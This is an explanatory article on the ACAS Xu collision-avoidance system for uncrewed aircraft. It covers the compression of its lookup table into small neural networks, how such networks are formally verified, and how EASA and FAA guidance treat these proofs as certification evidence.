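# Neural network verification as certification evidence for ACAS Xu and other learned avionics

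## ACAS Xu, its neural networks and how avionics are approved

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It tracks nearby traffic and, when another aircraft comes dangerously close, recommends a manoeuvre, called an advisory, to the remote pilot or the aircraft's flight controls. It belongs to the ACAS X family, whose airliner version, ACAS Xa, succeeds the TCAS II equipment that large commercial aircraft carry today. ACAS Xu picks its advisories using a very large table of scores that its designers computed in advance. From 2016 onwards, researchers compressed an early form of that table into small neural networks, which became the standard test case for neural network verification. Verification means proving that a network meets a stated requirement for every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. The value of such a proof to a regulator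 depends on what the networks replace and on the evidence regulators normally expect before they approve avionics, the electronic systems of an aircraft.

Flight rules in the United States require pilots to see and avoid other traffic, but an uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to do this. The published standard for ACAS Xu is EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), numbered ED-275 in Europe and issued by the American standards body RTCA as DO-386. It covers two functions that replace the pilot's visual lookout. One gives early guidance so that the aircraft stays well clear of others. The other is a last resort against collision, and its advisories take priority over instructions from air traffic control. The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each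 other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

### How the table produces an advisory

The research on neural networks concerns the horizontal half of the system, which advises turns. Seven quantities describe an encounter with one other aircraft, the "intruder": its distance, its bearing from the nose of the uncrewed aircraft (the "ownship"), its heading relative to the ownship's, the speeds of both aircraft, the time left until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system gives one of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no manoeuvre is necessary), "weak left" or "weak right" (a turn at 1.5 degrees per second), and "strong left" or "strong right" (a turn at 3 degrees per second).

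The scores come from a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of making decisions in sequence when the outcome of each is uncertain. It has a set of states (here, encounter geometries), a set of actions (the advisories), a probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ a moment later, and a reward R(s, a), which is negative for anything costly. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, set out the calculation. Every score Q(s, a) starts at zero, and a computer then applies one update over and over:

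Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, the maximum is over the advisories a′ available there, and γ is a discount factor that makes the process converge. After enough rounds, Q(s, a) is the expected long-run value of giving advisory a now and the best advisories from then on. This method is called dynamic programming. The score of a state two minutes before a collision depends on the scores of the states that could follow it, so all the looking ahead is done on the ground, before the flight.

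The reward function encodes the designers' judgement. In HCAS, an open-source horizontal model that Julian and Kochenderfer built for research, near mid-air collisions carry a penalty, but so do alerts, reversals of an advisory's direction, changes in its strength, and declaring the conflict over while the aircraft are still on a collision course. HCAS uses a simple model of uncertainty in which each aircraft's turn rate is at the middle of its permitted range with probability 0.5 and at each extreme with probability 0.25, so a single state and advisory lead to nine possible successor states.

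About once a second in flight, the system looks up the scores for the current state and issues the advisory with the best one. Because sensors are imperfect, a filter supplies a weighted set of possible states, and the system averages each advisory's scores over that set before comparing them. When there are several intruders, the system combines the scores for each. Both steps need the scores for all five advisories, so a compressed version of the table cannot keep only the best advisory for each state.

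### From two gigabytes to three megabytes

A grid over seven quantities grows quickly. The dynamic programming originally produced hundreds of gigabytes of output, according to Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Engineers had already reduced this by a factor of 180 by dropping grid points where the scores varied smoothly. That left 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which take up more than 2 GB. Modern memory chips can easily hold that much, but certifying a new aircraft computer is slow and expensive, so the researchers wanted something that ran on existing hardware and took 120 MB as a safe target. Memory is still limited. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites 512 MB in the latest variants of one widely known flight management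 computer.

Conventional compression could not make the table small enough while keeping it accurate. In 2016 Julian, Lopez and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, tried using the table's symmetries to shrink it. The most faithful version still took 813 MB, and the smallest, at 173 MB, changed the best advisory in nearly 12% of states. Decision trees of up to 100 MB gave the wrong advisory in more than 6% of states.

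The same 2016 paper introduced the neural network. A network of this kind is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights and biases, arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a bias, and applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Each unit leaves a positive value unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The network is therefore piecewise linear, with one linear function for each combination of units that are on and off, and many verification methods use this property. The first network had about 600,000 parameters and occupied 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size. Its best advisory differed from the table's at about 2% of grid points.

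Getting even that close took a special loss function, the measure of error that training drives down. Ordinary mean squared error treats all numerical errors alike. In many states the best and second-best scores are almost equal, so a tiny numerical error can swap them, and networks trained in the ordinary way kept the table's turn advisories only 72 to 74% of the time. The researchers made the penalty lopsided. In the 2019 version, with e for the network's score minus the table's and N for the number of advisories, the penalty is:

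- e² if the error is in the harmless direction (the best advisory rated too high, or another rated too low);
- 40 · (e² + |e|) if an advisory other than the best is rated too high;
- 40 · (N − 1) · (e² + |e|) if the best advisory is rated too low.

With five advisories, the penalty is 0.01 for overrating the best one by 0.1 and 17.6 for underrating it by the same amount. The 2016 version used a simpler formula and raised agreement on turn advisories to between 90 and 94%. A heavy penalty makes wrong advisories less common but does not rule them out.

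One large network took 50 times as long as a table lookup, which was a problem because the computer may have to run it hundreds of times within a second when there are up to 30 intruders. Julian and colleagues therefore split the training data by previous advisory (five values) and time to loss of vertical separation (nine values), and trained a separate small network for each of the 45 combinations. Only one of these networks has to run for any given state, and the running time dropped slightly below that of a table lookup.

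The networks that later researchers analysed have this form. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes 45 networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each has five inputs (the two quantities used for the split are left out), six hidden layers with a total of 300 ReLU units, and five outputs. That works out to 50 units per layer and 13,305 parameters per network. The 2018 paper gives 45 units per layer, so the two papers evidently describe slightly different batches. The best advisory has the lowest score in the *Reluplex* networks but the highest in the 2018 paper.

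Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million encounters with sensor noise to test how well the compressed system avoided collisions. In the results below, a "split" is an alert interrupted by a premature "clear of conflict".

| Version | Near mid-air collision | Alert | Reversal | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| 45 networks, first attempt | 1.846 × 10⁻⁴ | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
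| 45 networks, final | 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The first attempt was about a quarter worse than the table on the most important measure, partly because of a sharp step in the table's scores, where a penalty applied inside a narrow band of states but not immediately outside it. A network is a continuous function, so it reproduces such a step badly, and the errors spread to other states. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output afterwards. They also retrained the networks to match the advisories produced after the system adjusts the scores in flight. The final version does less than 2% better than the table on collisions, which is too small a difference to support a strong conclusion, and it reverses direction more often. It seems fair to say that it performs about as well as the table in simulation, which is close to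 the researchers' own conclusion. They add that millions of simulated encounters cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every possible state.

### The prototype, the standard and the research models

All of these networks compress an early prototype of ACAS Xu (Bak and Tran, 2022, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*) rather than the version in the published standard. The 2020 standard prescribes the algorithms in the programming language Julia, and the decision logic uses lookup tables. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, describe five tables for horizontal advisories, one for each previous advisory, with nearly 90 million states each. The prototype table had 120 million states in total.

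Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with their own tables and found agreement of 92 to 99% where the table gives "clear of conflict", but only 57 to 70% where it calls for a turn. They attribute the gap to the fact that neural networks approximate poorly near decision boundaries. Some of the gap may also arise because the networks learned from a different, coarser table.

There is no public sign that any authority has approved a neural version of ACAS Xu. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets minimum performance for each type of equipment in Technical Standard Orders. In a December status report, the FAA (2025) said it planned to reference DO-386 in TSO-C211a, its order on detect-and-avoid systems. That order took effect on 26 February 2026, according to the trade site Unmanned Airspace. The status report contains no neural version of ACAS Xu.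 Writing in 2026, Boniol and colleagues still describe neural networks as a proposed replacement for the tables, and Christensen and colleagues treat certification of a neural version as a goal. A revised standard does not look like a quick route to approval either. RTCA's *Draft minutes for Joint SC147/WG75 108th Plenary meeting on 12 June 2025* (2025) record that the FAA's programme office lacked the resources to update DO-386.

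Researchers outside the programme also face a shortage of data. They have the 45 trained networks, which are public, but not the table those networks approximate. When Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, asked for the table, its developers replied that they could not share it for regulatory reasons and pointed them to HCAS instead.

Julian and Kochenderfer published HCAS and its vertical counterpart, VCAS, with full source code. Both models were inspired by early versions of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa. HCAS has the same five turn advisories as ACAS Xu but fixes the two speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, which leaves 21.8 million states and only three network inputs. It uses 40 networks, each with five hidden layers of 25 units. VCAS has nine advisories to climb, descend or refrain from either. Its table of 36.4 million states takes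 1.22 GB, and nine networks totalling 103 KB reproduce the table's advisory 94.9% of the time, for an intruder in level flight. Anyone can regenerate the tables in minutes, so claims about HCAS and VCAS can be checked from end to end, unlike claims about the original networks. However, the two models are less realistic than the systems in the published standards, whose state spaces Christensen and colleagues estimate to be up to four orders of magnitude larger.

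### What approval of avionics normally involves

An aviation authority approves software largely on evidence of how its makers developed it. The governing document is DO-178C, and DO-254 is its counterpart for electronic hardware. The ACAS Xu standard requires compliance with both. The amount of work required depends on the development assurance level, which engineers assign according to how a failure could affect the aircraft and the people in it. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Levels B, C and D correspond to hazardous, major and minor consequences, and level E to none. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A software, 26 for level D and none for level E.

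Many of these objectives concern tracing. Engineers refine each system requirement into software requirements, then a design, then code, and they record every link. A reviewer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it, or trace a line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. Coverage measurements then show whether the tests reached all of the code. The tests must execute every statement at level C, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a compound decision can change the outcome by itself.

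Verification checks that engineers built the product as specified, and validation checks that the specification describes the right product. For a compressed ACAS Xu, the table serves as the specification, so comparing the network with the table is verification. Finding out whether the table's advisories keep aircraft apart is validation. A network that perfectly copied a bad table would pass verification but fail validation. The two can also conflict. In a simulated encounter shown by Julian and colleagues, the network avoids a near mid-air collision by turning the other way from the table, which is an error under its specification.

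The table fits ordinary approval practice fairly well, although nobody traces its 600 million scores individually. A short program reads the table, and the requirement to issue the best-scoring advisory can be traced to specific lines of that program. Each group of five scores applies only to the states nearest its grid point, so a reviewer who doubts an advisory can find the scores that produced it.

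A network's code is just as easy to trace, but a reviewer learns almost nothing from it. It multiplies, adds and applies ReLU, and it would be the same code if the weights were random. A single test input executes every statement. A modest set of inputs could switch each of the 300 units both on and off, but the units can combine in up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, each with its own linear formula from inputs to scores. The weights determine the network's behaviour, and no weight corresponds to a requirement such as turning right when an intruder closes in from the left. In an experiment in the 2018 paper, researchers tried to speed up the single large network by deleting its smallest weights a few at a time. With 60% gone, the rate of wrong advisories had doubled, and the changes appeared sporadically throughout the state space, because a weight in an early layer affects everything after it.

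Christensen and colleagues report that developers have fitted machine learning into conventional assurance up to level C for selected applications, such as recognising runway signs. They argue that standard methods are not enough above that level. One possible supplement is the proof procedure that Katz and colleagues used in 2017 to check ten properties of the 45 networks. A regulator can count such a proof only if there is an objective for it to satisfy, and DO-178C, which was written for code that people design line by line, has none for learned weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since drafted such objectives.

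## What EASA guidance asks for and where it accepts proofs

EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, March 2024) sets out objectives for learned components. Each objective states what an applicant, the company seeking approval, should show. Many also come with an "anticipated means of compliance", a method EASA expects to accept. EASA calls the framework AI trustworthiness and divides it into four building blocks. One of them, AI assurance, covers explainability, data recording and learning assurance, and learning assurance is the part that bears most directly on proofs about a network. Ordinary development assurance controls how engineers turn requirements into code. Because engineers don't write a network's weights themselves, learning assurance instead controls how they choose data, train the model and check the result, so that they can find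 and correct errors.

Issue 02 covers only the first two of EASA's three levels of AI system, which are based on how much the system leaves to a person. Level 1 systems support human decisions, Level 2 systems decide or act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems run with little or no human intervention in real time (EASA, 2026). A neural ACAS Xu that advised a remote pilot would probably count as Level 1. One that steered the aircraft itself could be Level 2 or Level 3, depending on how far the pilot could still intervene.

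Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, quote EASA's position that it will at first accept only applications whose learned components contain nothing at development assurance level A or B, the two most critical levels. Developers must also have trained those components offline by supervised learning. Networks that imitate the ACAS Xu table meet this condition because they learn from known scores before the flight. An applicant cannot claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. So if a safety assessment put collision avoidance at level B, EASA would not yet accept a neural network for it, even with proofs about the network's behavior.

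### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from system requirements to code, and the right side runs back up through tests of the code, the component and the whole system. EASA keeps this for the ordinary parts of a system and adds a second V for the learned part, which turns the drawing into a W. The steps run as follows:

1. **Requirements.** Engineers write down what the wider system needs from the learned component: safety, performance, security and function. They also define its operational design domain, the ranges and conditions of input within which it is meant to work, and the quality of data it needs.
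2. **Data management.** They collect, label and prepare the data, then divide it into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. **Learning process management.** They choose the type of model, the loss function and the training method. They also decide how they will measure stability and robustness and what results they will accept.
4. **Training and validation.** They train the model, measure it on the validation data and repeat until it performs well enough.
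5. **Learning process verification.** They check the trained model against the test data, its requirements and its stability and robustness targets. This completes the first V.
6. **Implementation.** They convert the trained model into software or hardware for the aircraft's computer.
7. **Verification and integration of the installed model.** They check that the conversion did not change the model's behaviour, then test it together with the rest of the system.
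8. **Verification of the verification.** They confirm that the earlier checks were complete and covered the whole design domain.

The compression of the ACAS Xu table would fit into this scheme fairly easily. Julian and colleagues' asymmetric loss function belongs to step 3, where EASA wants the applicant to explain how the loss relates to the performance measures. The division into 45 small networks belongs there too, because the description of the model's architecture should include any sub-models. Julian and colleagues also deleted small weights to speed up a network, which doubled the rate of wrong advisories in their experiment. This falls under objective LM-06, which requires the applicant to document any such optimisation and assess its effect on the model's behaviour.

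Engineers will repeat parts of the W many times. EASA warns that returning from step 5 to the data or the training settings may invalidate the test set, and the applicant may then need a new one. Engineers who adjust a model after seeing its test results have, in effect, used the test data to design it. Retraining also invalidates any proof about the network, because a proof holds for only one set of weights. Someone then has to run the verifier (the program that searches for a proof or a counterexample) again.

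### Generalisation bounds

Objective LM-04 requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds". A generalisation bound is a guaranteed limit on how much worse a model may do on unseen data than on its training data. Write E_in for the model's error on the training data and E_out for its expected error in operation. The generalisation gap is the distance between them:

G = |E_out − E_in|

Any finite sample of data could be unrepresentative by chance, so the guarantee is probabilistic. It has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is less than ε", where the applicant picks δ.

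Issue 02 gives one example, from a line of work that Vapnik and Chervonenkis began in 1971. With N training points, it reads:

G < √[ (d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N ]

Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the family can separate into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3 because they can separate some sets of three points in every possible way, but no set of four. The bound gets tighter with more data and looser with a larger d.

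HCAS, the open-source horizontal model, shows how this works out for a collision-avoidance network. Let the error be the share of states in which the network's advisory differs from the table's. Suppose that an HCAS network has about 21,100 weights and learned from 53,792 states, and use the number of weights as a stand-in for d. That is generous to the network, because the VC dimension of a deep ReLU network is generally larger than its number of weights. With δ = 0.05:

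- 2N/d = 107,584 / 21,100 ≈ 5.10, and its natural logarithm is about 1.63;
- d · ln(2N/d) ≈ 34,400, to which ln(1/δ) adds only 3;
- dividing by N gives about 0.64, and the square root is about 0.80.

This bound is useless because it can be weaker than random guessing. If the network disagreed with the table in 5% of its training states, the bound would guarantee only that it disagrees in at most 85% of the states it meets in operation, while picking one of the five advisories at random would be wrong 80% of the time.

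The formula gives a smaller gap for the HCAS networks that Julian and Kochenderfer published, because they are smaller and have more data. Each of the 40 networks has three inputs, five hidden layers of 25 units and five outputs, for a total of 2,830 weights and biases. The 21.8 million training states divide into about 545,000 per network. With these numbers the gap is about 0.18, so a network with a 5% error on its training states could still be wrong in 23% of other states. Reducing the gap to 0.01 would take roughly 350 million states per network.

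EASA concedes that for large models such as neural networks, the bounds are often too large unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data. It draws this from its 2020 project with the Swiss company Daedalean. The bounds are so large because the formula uses only the size of the data set and the flexibility of the whole family of networks, and nothing about the particular network that training produced. The guarantee therefore has to hold even if training produces the network in that family that fits the sample well and everything else badly. EASA allows for sharper bounds in future and mentions compressing the model as one way to get them.

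For the time being it points applicants to bounds that come from testing and do not depend on the model's complexity. Once training is over there is only one network to judge, and if the test data played no part in choosing it, a much simpler formula applies. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the difference between the error on n independent test points and the true error to

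√[ ln(2/δ) / (2n) ]

With 53,792 test points and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 0.006, more than a hundred times tighter than the 0.80 above. The drawback EASA mentions is that it requires a large test set on top of the training data. This requirement is easier to meet for a network that compresses a lookup table than for a camera system, because engineers can draw as many test states as they want and get the scores from the table.

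LM-14 then requires the applicant to check the promised bounds against the test set. This check makes sense for a bound calculated before testing, but it adds little for one calculated from the test data unless the applicant sets aside more data for the check.

Even a tight bound of this kind is a weak safety claim, because it limits only the average error over states drawn at random from the same distribution as the sample. The grid points of a table are not a random sample of real encounters, and an average does not show whether the errors cluster where two aircraft are about to collide. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a Collins Aerospace method that bounds the generalisation error by mathematical proof instead of statistics, so the bound has no confidence level. For a compressed table, a proof that compared the network with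 the table over every state would leave no unseen inputs. Issue 02 does not mention proofs under LM-04, so an applicant would have to persuade EASA to accept one there.

### Requirements, stability and robustness

LM-10, LM-12 and LM-13 are the learning objectives closest to what a verifier can prove. LM-11 sounds similar but concerns the training procedure. The table below lists them with the methods that EASA anticipates.

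| Objective | What the applicant should do | Method EASA anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| LM-10 | Verify the trained model against its requirements | Requirements-based testing, with an analysis showing that test cases cover every requirement |
| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | Managing the effects of changes in training data, random starting weights and training settings |
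| LM-12 | Verify the stability of the trained model over the whole design domain | Verification cases with realistic input disturbances, including edge and corner cases |
| LM-13 | Verify the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions | Test cases, including inputs outside the domain and adversarial inputs; formal methods "promising" |

Formal methods are mathematical techniques that establish a property for every input in a stated set. EASA names them under only one learning objective, LM-13, and adds that in the current state of research they appear to be "limited to local evaluations". It supports them most strongly under the implementation objective IMP-06, where it expects that specific methods, such as formal ones, will be needed to show that conversion preserved the model's properties.

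In Issue 02, EASA encourages formal methods for robustness, expects to need them or similar methods after conversion, and recommends testing for the model's requirements. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024), in a paper on predictive maintenance for aircraft, cite EASA's 2021 concept paper on Level 1 systems and describe regulators' guidance as advocating formal methods as a means of compliance, which is too strong a description of Issue 02.

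Most of the ten ACAS Xu properties that Katz and colleagues checked in 2017 are of the kind LM-10 covers. They require the network to give, or not to give, a certain advisory in a given region of encounters. A proof of such a property covers every state in the region. But the anticipated method for LM-10 is testing, and on a literal reading a company could meet it with a well-chosen set of test cases for each requirement and no proof.

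EASA's wording does not rule out a proof. It calls testing "recommended" under LM-10 but "necessary" under IMP-11, the corresponding objective for the installed model. LM-16, the closing check of the first V, requires coverage of the requirements by "verification methods", a broader term than tests. Aviation already has a precedent in DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C that lets developers of ordinary software replace some tests with formal proofs. It therefore seems reasonable to expect EASA to consider a proof under LM-10, though the applicant would have to make the case and would still need to test the installed model.

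Under LM-16, the applicant evaluates the trained model's performance with tests that cover all pairs of parameters in the design domain. The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network form ten pairs, but tests that cover every pair could still miss a fault that appears only for a particular combination of distance, bearing and heading.

#### What stability can mean for an advisory

LM-12 is about ordinary disturbances, such as sensor noise. The natural property for a collision-avoidance network says that small changes in the input leave the advisory alone. For a state x and a tolerance εᵢ on each input i, it reads:

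for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for all i, the advisory at x′ is the same as the advisory at x.

A verifier can try to prove this property for a chosen x. EASA wants stability verified throughout the design domain, but the property as written cannot hold everywhere in it. The network gives "strong left" in some states and "clear of conflict" in others, so the advisory must change somewhere between them, and two states on opposite sides of that border can be arbitrarily close. The lookup table has such borders too.

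An applicant therefore has to choose a weaker requirement. It might limit how far the five scores can move under a small disturbance, or forbid a jump from "strong left" to "strong right" while allowing changes between neighbouring advisories. Under EASA's LM-02, the applicant chooses the measure and the acceptable level, but the disturbances should represent those in the design domain. Much of the value of a stability proof depends on these choices, because a proof for disturbances of up to one foot would be of little use if the sensor's error were a hundred feet.

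Verifiers cannot help meet LM-11, which requires the applicant to examine what happens when training runs again with a few labels changed or with different random starting weights. A proof about one finished network gives no information about the other networks that the same procedure might have produced.

#### Robustness and the limit to local evaluations

LM-13 covers edge and corner cases inside the domain, inputs outside it, and "adversarial" cases, which EASA defines as cases that do not derive from the requirements but may still disrupt the component's expected behaviour. Cofer (2023) of Collins Aerospace compares robustness near the domain boundary to the abnormal-input tests that DO-178C already requires for ordinary software.

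EASA's example of a formal method here is a tool that searches for inputs that make the model go wrong. The tool uses mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation technique that can represent each ReLU unit as switched on or off. Engineers add the inputs it finds to the training data and retrain the model. This is a sensible way to improve a network, but it uses the verifier to produce better test cases. A search that runs to completion and finds nothing gives a stronger result, because then no such input exists in the region searched.

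The remark about local evaluations applies more to networks with many inputs than to those with few. A local evaluation covers a small neighbourhood around one input. Suppose a verifier can handle boxes spanning 2% of each input's range. Covering the three inputs of an HCAS network would take 50³, or 125,000, boxes, and covering the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network would take 50⁵, or about 312 million. For a camera image with thousands of pixels, no computer could check enough boxes. Verifiers can often handle much larger boxes when there are few inputs, and some of the 2017 properties cover a large part of the ACAS Xu input space. EASA wrote its guidance for machine learning in general, including systems that guide a landing by camera, so the remark is not a judgement on networks as small as these.

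### The ForMuLA project

EASA tried out formal methods before it finished Issue 02. It worked with Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, on a project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance), and the partners published their report in April 2023. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA's summary of the project, describes a deep-learning model that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. The estimates are used for maintenance on the ground.

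The partners used formal methods, together with supporting statistical techniques, on four tasks: assessing the quality of the data, and verifying the model's stability, its robustness and its intended behaviour. For an estimator, unlike a network that picks advisories, stability has a simple form. If f(x) is the predicted life and the sensor readings x change by no more than a set tolerance, the prediction should change by no more than some amount Δ:

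|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ Δ

Since the output is a number, there is no border at which it has to jump from one answer to another.

Collins researchers also formalized monotonicity as a property of a bearing-life estimator, and released the trained models and properties as a benchmark for verifiers. Monotonicity means that the output moves in only one direction as an input grows. For example, a bearing that shows more damage, with everything else equal, should not get a longer predicted life. This is a requirement in the sense of LM-10 because it expresses what engineers know about bearings. A proof covers every pair of readings in a region, while a test can compare only a few. ACAS Xu has few requirements this simple. A closer intruder usually calls for a stronger response, but an intruder that has already passed may call for none.

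EASA reports that the demonstrations gave concrete evidence of how formal methods can support verification. It says the methods can assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for a set of key objectives in Issue 02. Judging by subject, these are LM-12 (stability), LM-13 (robustness) and LM-10 (intended behaviour). The partners kept their discussion generic and did not recommend particular tools. They concluded that the tools need further development before they scale to machine-learning applications, and they left high-dimensional models for later research.

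The project's findings were broader than the guidance that followed. ForMuLA applied formal methods to intended behaviour and stability as well as robustness, but among the learning objectives in Issue 02, published in March 2024, EASA names formal methods only for robustness. This is partly because of the concern about scale, which EASA repeats under LM-13. The agency may also have hesitated to generalise from one estimator of bearing life, whose errors can lead a mechanic to inspect a bearing too early or too late, to systems whose wrong advisories can steer one aircraft into another. Collins had an interest in the outcome. Cofer's slides list among the project's goals that the company should propose formal methods as an anticipated means of compliance and establish itself as a leader in the area.

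ForMuLA fed into a larger research project, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), which EASA launched in May 2022 with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA lists the project's three subjects as representative data, guarantees of generalisation, and the robustness of models and learning algorithms. Issue 02 is least complete on these subjects, and under LM-04, LM-13 and LM-14 EASA notes that it expects MLEAP's results to refine the means of compliance. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* explains that the concept papers had identified several areas where finding practicable methods needed more research.

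### Which texts bind an applicant

Issue 02 is not binding. EASA states in it that the objectives are not yet definitive guidance and that following them does not guarantee approval. EASA may still refer to them in a particular project's Certification Review Item, a document that records how the agency and an applicant will handle a new or difficult issue. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, report that EASA had already worked this way with several manufacturers and suppliers.

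EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a draft for public comment. EASA wrote the notice in response to the European Union's AI Act, which has been in force since 1 August 2024 and sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 108 of the Act amends the basic EU regulation on aviation safety, so EASA has to fit those requirements into aviation rules. EASA says it aims to create a framework for trustworthy AI that serves the aviation domains the Act identifies and could later extend to others.

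*Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, 2025) gives the proposal's full title, which refers to detailed specifications with "acceptable means of compliance" and guidance material. An acceptable means of compliance is one recognised way to meet an EASA rule. An applicant may propose another, but must show that it satisfies the rule just as well. Proofs could therefore support an approval even if the final text recommended only tests.

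Unmanned Airspace reported at the launch that the notice covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems, and that EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to apply the general framework to each aviation domain's rules. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the first notice closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September. The second notice will matter more to anyone who wants to put a neural network in an aircraft, because it will connect the general requirements to the rules for approving the aircraft. EASA's terms of reference for the whole task list all related certification specifications among the texts to amend, and manufacturers of uncrewed aircraft among those affected.

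EASA published a Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Covering those operations brings in the kind of aircraft that ACAS Xu protects. Reinforcement learning is less relevant to the existing networks, which were trained to copy a table. EASA's consultation page still labels the document a proposal, so Issue 02 remains the latest final version. The numbers LM-04 to LM-14 come from Issue 02 and may change in a later issue.

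EASA has shown no sign of making proofs a general requirement. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal methods, runtime monitors and automatic generation of test data among the emerging techniques still being studied as acceptable means of compliance. EASA's September 2026 overview for Asia-Pacific regulators lists robustness testing as part of AI assurance and does not mention formal methods. The overview is only four pages long, so the omission is only weak evidence of the agency's views.

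#### The industry standard

European and American regulators both accept DO-178C, so an avionics company can use largely the same software evidence in Europe and the United States. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, a standards body for the aerospace and car industries, has been working on a similar standard for machine learning since 2019. The draft is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

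The draft uses a W-shaped process much like EASA's and places it between the existing standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware items. Its publication date has slipped repeatedly. The committee released a version for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and in the same month Jahn (2025) told an FAA meeting to expect publication in June 2026. The committee's page (EUROCAE, *WG-114*) now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and use cases are due in mid-2027.

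The standard's first edition covers only levels C and D, because the committee, which includes the regulators, could not agree on guidance for levels A and B. Its publication would therefore not help a level B collision-avoidance system. The standard will not be binding by itself, since EASA and the FAA must each recognise it before applicants can rely on it. EASA worries that it will be published too late for the rulemaking.

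| Text | Position in late 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Final, March 2024 | No, but EASA can apply it in a single project |
| NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026; responses pending in September | No, a proposal |
| Second notice | Planned, to apply the framework to each aviation domain | No |
| Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed in August 2026 | No |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due at the end of 2026 | No, and regulators must first recognise it |
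| AI Act | In force since August 2024 | Yes, and it reaches aviation through changes to aviation's own rules |

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has instead started from individual products. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise, contains principles but no detailed certification rules. Under the roadmap, applicants should work within existing processes where those are adequate. The FAA will begin with "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed in service, and leave "learning" systems for later. It wants to start with low-criticality functions and gain experience in lower-risk settings, which it says include uncrewed aircraft.

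That last idea suits ACAS Xu less well than it seems to, because the intruder that the uncrewed aircraft has to avoid may be full of passengers. Having no crew on board therefore does little to reduce the harm from a bad advisory.

When a project raises a question that existing rules do not answer, the FAA and the applicant settle it in an Issue Paper. Collins Aerospace used this process for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins replaced a computationally heavy algorithm with a compact neural network, for much the same reason that researchers compressed the ACAS Xu table. It deliberately chose a level D function, since the pilot can ignore the recommendation.

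The company first submitted a white paper on the network's design and design domain, its training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then agreed on a method of compliance, which applies to several Technical Standard Orders, and recorded it in an approved Issue Paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, mention no formal proof in their account. The case shows that an applicant in the United States can agree on a route to approval for a small network based on data, documentation and tests. It is little evidence about collision avoidance, where the pilot may have seconds to react or no part in the decision.

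The FAA also has doubts about ED-324, which it finds too concerned with the development process and not enough with the finished product. At meetings with industry it has described characteristics of a trained model that applicants should turn into requirements and then support with evidence:

- precision, or how closely the output matches the expected output in the data;
- behaviour inside and outside the design domain;
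- expected error in use, as a statistical measure;
- level of confidence in the output;
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input does;
- completeness of the data over the range of valid inputs.

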